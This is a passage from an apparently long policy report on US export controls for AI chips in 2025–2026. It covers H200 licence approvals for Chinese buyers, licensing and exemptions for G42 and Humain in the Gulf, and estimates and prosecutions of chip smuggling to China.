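| Great Wall Motor | Not reported | Not reported | 4,800 |
| BYD | 4,000 | | 4,000 |

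These buyers account for 585,060 chips, leaving about 295,000 for others. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that the applications also included one for Tesla's operations in Shanghai, but does not say whether BIS approved it.

In seven cases, BIS approved exactly 75,000 chips from one supplier to one buyer. Alibaba wanted about 950,000 chips and received approval for 75,000, while Tencent received approval for all 150,000 it had requested, half from each supplier. This suggests that officials applied an unpublished limit of 75,000 chips per customer from each supplier, and that some applicants knew about it. The January rule contains no such limit, but Nvidia's statement that the approvals came with "limited volumes" is consistent with one.

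Even a quarter of the request was a large amount of computing power. If all 879,868 chips had been H200s, the slower of the two models, their total TPP would have been about 13.9 billion, more than 17 times the standard national cap in the abandoned worldwide rule.

### What became of the other applications

About 2.56 million chips had no approval on May 11. Some reports treated these as refusals. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, a German news summary, carries a heading that two-thirds of the applications had been rejected. A Russian report, *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026), gives a breakdown that contradicts this:

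| Status on May 11, 2026 | Applications |
|---|---|
| Approved | 21 |
| Still under review | 23 |
| Returned without action | 9 |
| Denied | 1 |
| Total | 54 |

BIS had formally denied one of 54 applications. More applications were pending than approved, and BIS may have approved some of the pending ones after May.

The returned applications included five from Nvidia for more than 1.1 million chips for ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. HeadTopics reports these as rejections too. The practical result for Nvidia was the same as a rejection, although a return is not a denial and the company could apply again.

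BIS had little reason to approve these five applications, because the January rule had kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. According to the Russian report, US officials feared that the data centres would help Chinese companies get around the export controls. Nvidia may have hoped that the president's announcement had made officials more flexible than the rule required. The 23 pending applications, four other returned ones and the one that was denied covered the remaining unapproved chips, fewer than 1.5 million.

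### From approval to delivery

A licence allowed Nvidia or AMD to ship chips, but for months neither did. On February 24, 2026, David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The committee's records show that no approved chips had shipped by May 11. Deliveries had begun by the time Kessler appeared before the committee on July 14, but only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

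Both governments contributed to the delay. On the American side, Nvidia said the review and licensing process took more than half a year. It took that long despite reported pressure from above. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told officials drafting the export terms in January that he had met Trump and that the president wanted the process to move quickly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

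Meanwhile, China was deciding whether it wanted the chips. Lawfare described the Chinese government early in 2026 as both approving and throttling H200 imports. Eastland and Ford write that China first allowed sales during Nvidia's quarter that ended in July. By then BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips, so Chinese permission was probably the main remaining obstacle for those orders, although each shipment also had to pass the laboratory test.

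*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that in August China was letting in H200s for ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case import licences. It also reported that each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That limit is higher than the 75,000 Nvidia chips in the May records.

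China's condition that most of the chips stay outside the mainland is hard to reconcile with the US policy, which favours chips for use inside China. Hong Kong could satisfy both governments, because the EAR treat it as part of China. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Malaysia, so a data centre there would not satisfy the US.

Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. That was about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1% in the previous quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would be about 80,000 H200s, roughly a seventh of the maximum number that Nvidia could have had approved by May. A 25% duty on the full amount would be $600 million, but the actual sum depends on the chips' import value.

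Nvidia had halted all H200 shipments to China, including those with US approval, Colette Kress told investors on November 17. Kress had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned on November 12. The halt was Nvidia's own decision, as the licences and the January rule were still in force. It came in a week when Commerce announced its rule on rented computing power and Congress was investigating the company's sales.

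### The dispute over the approvals

Mast had opposed the sales from the beginning. At a committee hearing on January 14, the day after BIS announced the rule, he warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Matt Pottinger, the former deputy national security adviser, said at the same hearing that the sales would speed up China's military modernisation. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that the White House's top technology adviser defended the decision in public testimony.

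When the committee released the records, critics focused on the buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of helping China's military, and they received approval for 272,000 chips, 31% of the total. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, calling this "astonishing". Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that he questioned whether Commerce had carried out "any serious national security review".

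The 31% figure relies partly on later events. The Pentagon listed Tencent in January 2025. It added the other three in February 2026 but soon withdrew that list, and formally added them only in June. On May 11, only Tencent's 150,000 chips, 17% of the total, were for a listed company. Legally, the list mainly restricts what the Pentagon may buy, and it does not prohibit exports. The export rules define military end users separately, and a listed company does not automatically meet that definition.

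These points weaken the statistic more than they weaken McGuire's question. Commerce approved chips for Tencent more than a year after the Pentagon had listed it, and the withdrawn February list showed what the Pentagon thought of the others. The published accounts do not show whether the Pentagon, one of the reviewing agencies, objected to these sales, so they do not establish how serious the review was.

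Mast also attacked the approval of applications that named two suspected smuggling fronts as installers. According to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), his committee pointed out that every Nvidia and AMD application had described the risk of diversion as "low". Applicants have an obvious reason to choose that answer, and if all 54 applications contain it, officials would have to rely on their own checks to tell safe buyers from risky ones. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused BIS of failing to enforce its rules.

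Commerce replied that its licensing followed the January rule, under which applications had to meet significant additional security requirements to qualify for case-by-case review. A BIS spokesperson added that the agency had given Congress details of both approved and rejected applications. AMD said it complied with US export law and had rigorous compliance procedures. Nvidia stressed the strict conditions and limited volumes, and its spokesperson John Rizzo said all its shipments had been legal and authorised, according to Dhar in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*.

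McGuire asked how carefully officials applied the rules, but the companies' replies address whether they obeyed them. Commerce comes closer to answering him by describing what applicants had to submit, but it doesn't explain how BIS verified it. Several of the most important certifications depend on information from the Chinese buyer, including its list of renters and its procedures for screening them. Judging the review would require the agencies' recommendations on each application and the conditions attached to the 21 approvals.

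## Licences for the Gulf states, 2023 to 2026

US policy on chip sales to the Gulf states mostly loosened, while policy on sales to China went back and forth. In early 2023 a company in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could buy Nvidia's best chips without a US licence, but by the end of that year it needed one. Since July 2026 a few listed buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have not needed a licence, but Saudi and Qatari companies still have to apply.

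### Why Gulf buyers came under licence

In late August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that the government had begun requiring a licence for some sales of its A100 and H100 chips to the Middle East. Fox News reported that the change also affected AMD. Officials gave no public reason. A Commerce spokesperson said the administration "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East", which was literally true because a licence requirement is not a ban, although buyers cannot receive chips while their applications are pending.

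The October 2023 rule turned these private instructions into a public requirement for all the Gulf states. Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023) describes extending the controls to more countries as a way to prevent circumvention.

The simplest way to circumvent the controls was diversion. A trading company in the UAE, a large re-export hub, could order servers and send them on to China. A Chinese company could also rent chips in the Gulf over a network, which the headquarters test did not prevent. The Gulf states had cheap energy and plenty of capital, so they were a likely place for large data centres with room for Chinese tenants.

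American officials were also worried about G42, the UAE's main AI firm, which had worked with Huawei and held investments in Chinese technology companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. Even if G42 bought chips openly and kept them in Abu Dhabi, it could still share computing power or expertise with Chinese partners.

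### G42, Huawei and Microsoft

In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. Its investment fund sold its Chinese holdings soon afterwards. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud.

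Under the deal, G42 agreed to use American rather than Chinese technology, according to Silicon UK. The publication quotes Tarun Chhabra, then a White House technology adviser, calling Microsoft's role as an alternative to Huawei "generally a positive development". The companies also gave security assurances they had negotiated with both governments. Smith told Reuters that if G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London and would not have to rely on Emirati courts.

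The promise to remove Huawei equipment was easier to check, because an inspector can see who made the servers in a building. Establishing who uses them and for what is much harder. The arrangement also relied on a private company to enforce commitments that mattered to US security, and that company, Microsoft, had $1.5 billion invested in the firm it was supposed to police.

### Approving a data centre in advance

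The Microsoft deal did not give G42 a licence. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that officials had slowed decisions on large orders for the Middle East while reviewing the security risks. On September 30, BIS announced a programme intended to speed up licensing by approving a data centre once instead of judging every order.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, an approved data centre could receive nearly any controlled item it needed, including AI chips, but not military goods. An applicant had to accept the following conditions, which Silicon UK describes:

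- It had to disclose its current and potential customers, its business activities, its access restrictions and its cybersecurity.
- It had to report to the US government and allow American officials to inspect the site.
- It had to accept limits on the quantity and type of technology it received.
- Its government might have to give assurances about how the technology would be used.

Inspections addressed the risk of diversion by letting officials count the chips, and customer disclosures addressed the risk of rental to Chinese companies. A single-order licence could have included similar conditions, but each new order would have required another application.

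The data-centre programme had existed in this form for less than four months when the January 2025 worldwide rule reorganised it. The large Gulf approvals of 2025 came through licences and government-to-government deals instead. BIS abolished the programme in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### The agreements of May 2025

Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in the week that BIS announced it would not enforce the worldwide rule. In Riyadh, Nvidia said it would supply several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. The first delivery was to be 18,000 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

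The plan for Abu Dhabi was larger. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. The governments did not publish that number, but they announced a campus that G42 would build and operate with US companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives its planned capacity as 5 gigawatts and its area as 10 square miles. The computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers [the largest cloud companies] and approved cloud service providers", and the two governments would work together to check customers' identities.

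Humain's more recent plans give an idea of how many chips such a campus could hold. The company expects to run about 6,000 current Nvidia chips on 14 megawatts, so:

5,000 MW × (6,000 ÷ 14) ≈ 2.1 million chips

At 500,000 chips a year, filling the campus would take a little over four years.

In return, the Gulf states promised to invest in the United States, with pledges of $1.4 trillion from the UAE and $600 billion from Saudi Arabia. According to the administration, the UAE also agreed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. This condition answered one objection to the deal in advance, since American computing power would grow alongside the campus. It is hard to say whether the American data centres would have been built anyway, because their developers had plenty of other investors.

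### From promise to delivery

Every supplier still needed a licence after the agreements. Five months later, Nvidia's deal with the UAE had stalled, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the Emirati investments settled before he approved the chips. According to Bloomberg, BIS then licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies' projects in the UAE, but none for G42.

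Microsoft had received licences before the others. It disclosed in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it accumulate chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 A100s, and that in September the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400. The newer licences covered GB300s, a more advanced Blackwell product.

G42 and Humain received their own approvals on November 19, 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions.

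| Date of approval | Recipient | Quantity | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 20, 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | In place by November 2025 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Not reported |
| By October 2025 | US companies' projects in the UAE | Several billion dollars' worth | Not reported |
| November 2025 | G42, UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s | First chips expected in early 2026 |
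| November 2025 | Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s | First shipment arrived in December 2025 |

A GB300 is at least as fast as a B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. Each of the two November approvals therefore allowed at least:

35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion TPP

That is about 1.6 times the standard national cap in the abandoned worldwide rule, and at least three times Microsoft's total if Microsoft's "equivalents" are based on TPP. But G42's approval covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the reported preliminary agreement.

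Within weeks of Humain getting permission, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced on LinkedIn that the first Nvidia shipment had arrived and that his team wanted it running by the new year, according to the Arabic business magazine Amwal. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026, Humain was also serving customers on systems with AMD's MI355X chips.

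After waiting six months for approval, G42 still had to wait for the chips. In January 2026 it expected the first ones within a few months, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026). They were meant for Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) still projected the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year, but described the project's progress as unclear. The phases after the first gigawatt were still only planned.

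Licensing accounts for only part of this delay. War with Iran began in February 2026, and in March Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target. According to Reuters' sources, the UAE has since been redrawing the campus as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so splitting up the campus could make it less useful for training frontier models.

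### The UAE's new status

The war also helped the UAE obtain a change it had wanted for years to its place in the export rules. According to the Wall Street Journal, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Emirati officials then asked the White House for the change, citing India, which had gained better trade terms after becoming a Major Defense Partner of the United States in 2016. The UAE had held the same status since September 2024.

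BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries that raise concerns about chemical weapons and missiles, and put it in A:5, a group of close partners (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). It published the change on July 14, 2026, with effect from July 10. The move made more licence exceptions available for many kinds of goods (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*, 2026).

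For AI chips, however, moving to A:5 did not have its usual effect. The 2023 licence requirement exempted countries in that group, so the move would have let anyone in the UAE buy H100s or GB300s freely. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE alone and exempted a list of buyers:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. State-owned companies, government contractors and recipients of government grants do not qualify through this exemption.
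- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- **G42 and Core42**, G42's cloud and computing subsidiary, until April 6, 2027.

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. An unlisted distributor may handle the sale, but it cannot supply the chips to an unlisted company. Listed buyers remain subject to the restrictions on weapons, military intelligence and Chinese-headquartered companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund and a large backer of American AI companies, is not on the list, but BIS promised to review applications involving it favourably.

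The worldwide rule was still in the regulations, although BIS was not enforcing it. The law firm Akin noted in its analysis of the July rule, published on Mondaq, that BIS had changed the regulation itself only for the weaker chips in 3A090.b. For the stronger chips, the listed buyers had to rely on a statement in the rule's preamble that BIS would not enforce the requirement against them. G42's right to buy GB300s without a licence therefore depended on that statement.

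Other companies can ask BIS to add them by requesting an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS informs the company within another five days. This process is much faster than the ordinary 90-day limit and leaves out the Defense and Energy Departments, which normally review licence applications. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* cautioned that some commercial companies could benefit less in practice than the headlines implied.

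### What G42 and Core42 must do by April 2027

The 270 days run from July 10, 2026, to April 6, 2027.

BIS wrote that if the two firms "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply for an advisory opinion to keep their status. If BIS takes the full 35 days, they would need to apply by about March 2 to get an answer in time.

BIS did not define "US company". The political economist June Park points out in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) that the term could mean a company that has its headquarters in the United States, has an American parent, or is mostly owned by Americans. People familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that G42 planned to become mostly American-owned. Park thinks the Emiratis are more likely to find another way to keep their current status than to restructure G42.

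Restructuring alone may not be enough. Under a note to the list, the authorisation expires automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice. Even if G42 had a head office in Delaware and American shareholders by then, it would want BIS to confirm in writing that it still qualified.

If the authorisation lapses, G42 will not have to return its chips, but suppliers will need licences for new shipments. The administration can therefore use the deadline to press G42 on its ownership and customers. The deadline would be more useful if BIS had published what it wanted from the company.

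### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the November 2026 rule

Saudi Arabia and Qatar gained nothing from the July rule. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* said that no other country in the Middle East, including Israel, has the UAE's new status. This is accurate for the other Gulf states, but the comparison with Israel is misleading for AI chips because the 2023 rule already exempted Israeli buyers.

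Saudi Arabia and Qatar remain in Country Group D:4, and Morrison Foerster explain that the November 2026 rule put the old licence requirement for that group back into the regulations. Humain therefore depends on its licences, which Park warned "may be ephemeral" because officials can revoke a licence for a particular product or user. The UAE's list is more secure, although BIS can change it with another rule. Qatar is in a weaker position than Saudi Arabia or the UAE, as the November 2025 announcement authorising G42 and Humain included no Qatari company.

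Park attributes the gap partly to defence ties and partly to compliance. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities, and it is not clear whether Humain has anything similar. Ties to China explain less of the gap because both countries have them. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment, but the Emirati state funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China, and Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

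The November 2026 rule left the UAE's position much as it was but gave it a firmer legal basis. When BIS repealed the worldwide licence requirement, the UAE was no longer in any country group that needed a licence for the strongest chips, so BIS wrote a requirement that names the UAE. According to Holland & Knight, it exempts transactions that involve only preapproved entities. Most other applications for the UAE have a presumption of approval. The rule's separate control on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies worldwide. BIS had already stated in July that being on the Emirati list did not override controls of that type, so G42 can buy chips without a licence unless they are for a large Chinese tenant.

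### Binding the Gulf or moving computing power abroad

Supporters of these deals argue that they tie the Gulf to American technology. EnterpriseAM found that nearly all of the UAE's access depends on Nvidia, and that much of the software comes from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. Switching to AMD or Qualcomm would not end this dependence, because their chips need the same US approvals. Data centres also need new generations of chips every few years, so an Emirati official tempted to let Huawei back in would have to consider the risk of losing the next delivery.

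G42's break with Huawei is the best evidence for this argument. The company changed its suppliers, investments and partners in the hope of getting chips, before any large approval. This suggests that withholding licences gave the United States much of its influence. The United States could also ask for a lot, at least for a few years, because the competing offer was weak. Huawei's small output in 2025 could not have equipped a campus for two million chips.

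The opposing worry is that this influence fades once the chips arrive. The US government can refuse the next order and punish a violation, but it cannot easily recover hardware from another country. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help in the war with Iran did not show that it could keep a data centre secure. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the commentary on the July rule as inaccurate and argued that the rule would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

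The strikes on Amazon's data centres showed the more immediate danger that a missile can destroy a building even when an American company owns the chips, screens every customer and complies with every rule. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones.

Whether the deals add to the world's computing power or move some of it abroad depends on what limits the construction of data centres. If the limit is electricity, a chip sent to Abu Dhabi may be one that could not have been powered in Virginia. The National puts the queue of projects waiting to connect to the American grid at about 2,300 gigawatts, although many of them will never be built. If the limit is TSMC's output, each chip sent to the Gulf leaves one fewer for American buyers. BIS made exporters certify that H200 sales to China would not delay American orders. It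 imposed no such test on the UAE, stating only that licence-free access would not compromise the construction of American data centres.

American AI companies also depend on Gulf money. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a further OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion in November 2026 (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the large American cloud companies, so he doubts that a change of power in Congress would reverse the policy. If he is right, using the leverage that the licences are supposed to give the US government would also harm US interests.

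Critics also point to the Trump family's financial ties with Tahnoon. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said at a hearing in July that the chip decision looked like a possible "pay-to-play scheme". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, replied that he had not discussed Emirati chips with the Trump family or the company's executives, and the White House has denied any conflict of interest. The timing does not prove an exchange, and the UAE's part in the war is another plausible reason for the July decision. But the war cannot explain the large sales to the UAE that the administration approved before it began.

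The licences have tied the Gulf to American suppliers, and American companies would control most of the planned capacity. The stronger objection to the licences is that American control over a data centre near Abu Dhabi, unlike control over one in Texas, depends on Emirati cooperation and on air defence.

### What local developers receive

Most of the computing power announced for the Gulf is for American tenants. Under the preliminary agreement that Reuters described, 80% of the UAE's chips would go to US companies. According to the official announcement, the campus is reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, so an Emirati developer can use it only as a customer of one of these companies.

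The Saudi company Humain reached an agreement with Nvidia in October 2026 that covers 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips. The National reports how the companies plan to divide the power and chips. The chip numbers for the two parts due in 2027 are estimated from each part's share of the power.

| User | Power | Chips | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain Cloud | 14 MW | About 6,000 | Late 2026 |
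| An unnamed US client | 50 MW | About 15,000 | June 2027 |
| Humain Cloud | 20 MW | About 6,000 | July or August 2027 |

The US client would get about 60% of the power and 56% of the chips. The other 12,000 chips would serve Humain Cloud's customers, who include Saudi government bodies and businesses and may include foreign companies. The 2027 deliveries still depend on final agreements. Amazon also plans to install and run up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, according to Amwal, more than four times the number approved for Humain in November 2025.

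Luma AI, a Californian developer of video models, was one of the first companies to announce a move to Saudi computing power. Humain had led a $900 million investment round in the company, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*, so Saudi money helped to create the demand for Saudi data centres. Humain also offers smaller Saudi firms a ready-made system that would help them run models but not train frontier ones. It launched the system with AMD in August 2026 for companies starting to use AI in industries such as oil, finance and manufacturing, according to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026).

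The state-backed companies are the best-placed local developers. Humain is training an Arabic chatbot on its model, ALLAM, and can give its own projects priority on its hardware. G42 has a similar advantage in the UAE until at least April 2027. A public research university's position there is less clear, because the exemption for government agencies excludes recipients of government grants.

A start-up in Dubai that wants to own 500 GB300s needs a supplier with a licence, or must get itself added to the Emirati list. It can avoid both by renting from Core42, Microsoft or Oracle, which can import chips without a licence. The July rule made computing power easier to get in the UAE mainly by strengthening the companies that rent it out. A local developer's access therefore depends in practice on how much capacity those companies have left after serving their American tenants.

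## Smuggling, prosecutions and chip tracking

Until November 2026, companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence if they passed the headquarters test. Many of the known smuggling routes began with a legal sale of this kind, followed by illegal re-export to China. Nobody can count the chips smuggled this way, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found.

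### How many chips

Others have built on estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds of restricted chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China that year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did so in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

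CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the second, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying large quantities from server makers and passing on a portion. The researchers did not know how many fronts there were or how much each ordered, so they drew plausible values at random many times and reported the spread of the results. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with a combined stock of about 100,000 H100s, although they called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

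Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, extends the estimate to the end of 2025 in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It counts chips in H100 equivalents because newer chips are faster. It estimates the total in two ways, from the chips that left legitimate supply chains and from the chips on sale in China.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
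| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100 equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100 equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is about 13 times the standard national cap in the abandoned worldwide rule, and Epoch AI estimates that it is roughly a third of China's total computing power.

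To estimate diversion, Epoch AI added up every public allegation and got about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up 89% of that total. Epoch AI then assumed, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling. Dividing 282,000 by 0.25 gives 1.1 million. The published median is about half as large because Epoch AI also allowed for false allegations and for chips that never arrived.

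The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%, and no chip data can settle the question. The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by sales per seller, both of which are also uncertain. The similar results support each other less than they appear to, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both borrowed from CNAS's model.

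Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000. That seems slightly too confident, since its own range starts at 290,000 and it accepts that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Without Megaspeed, the allegations come to about 171,000. Still, it is hard to doubt that tens of thousands of chips were smuggled, because prosecutors have described in detail shipments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and one of the men they charged has admitted his part.

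### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer, a California company, builds AI servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and an outside broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. They did not charge the company.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use and sent them on to China. The widely quoted figure of about $2.5 billion covers the servers the company bought in 2024 and 2025, most of which prosecutors say went to China. The only amount they specify for the alleged shipments to China is at least $510 million, over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

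The worldwide licence rule was due to apply from mid-May 2025. In January, Liaw allegedly wrote, "We need to speed these up before May 13!", according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. If the message is genuine, at least one alleged smuggler expected the rule to make smuggling harder. That is some of the best evidence in the rule's favour, although the rule might only have pushed the group into splitting its orders among more companies.

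The case also shows the limits of physical inspection. Super Micro's own auditors examined the buyer's stock in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer inspected it that December. Prosecutors allege that the group prepared non-working replicas for both visits, after the real servers had gone to China.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, under a deal with prosecutors. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for November 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Chang has not appeared in court.

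Sun's plea establishes his own guilt, but it does not prove the charges against Liaw or show what Super Micro's management knew. The company said in August that its current senior leaders had been unaware of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the company gave only limited cooperation to a separate investigation there, a claim Super Micro disputes. Press reports have named Alibaba as a recipient of the servers, which Alibaba denies.

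### Smaller cases and a small enforcement budget

The conviction of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, was the first in an AI chip diversion case, according to the US attorney in Houston. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that he and his company, Hao Global, admitted a scheme involving H100s and H200s, and that prosecutors traced more than $50 million of the scheme's funding to China. Officials stopped many of the chips, but Epoch AI counts 1,776 that reached China, based on the plea deal. The court unsealed the case on December 8, 2025, the day President Trump announced the H200 sales to China.

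Prosecutors have brought several other cases. The Yeshiva World's *Feds Charge Four in Nvidia Chip Export Plot to China, Hong Kong* covers a November 2025 indictment, and the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged plan to route chips through Thailand. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use the servers they bought. PC Gamer's *Singapore case of fraudulent AI chip shipments to China* reports that the servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and that it was unclear whether Malaysia was their final destination.

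| Defendants | Amount involved | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | $160 million | Pleaded guilty |
| Sun (Super Micro case) | $2.5 billion in purchases | Pleaded guilty, awaiting sentence |
| Liaw (Super Micro case) | Same | Pleaded not guilty |
| Chang (Super Micro case) | Same | Charged, a fugitive |
| Four men, November 2025 | Millions of dollars | Charged |
| Three people, alleged Thailand route | Millions of dollars | Charged |
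| A Californian man, October 2026 | $300 million | Charged |
| Three men in Singapore | $390 million | Charged with fraud |
| Nine people in Taiwan | Not reported | Charged |

US investigators depend heavily on other governments in chip smuggling cases. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI points out, so the authorities have to catch a shipment before it arrives or trace how it got there afterwards.

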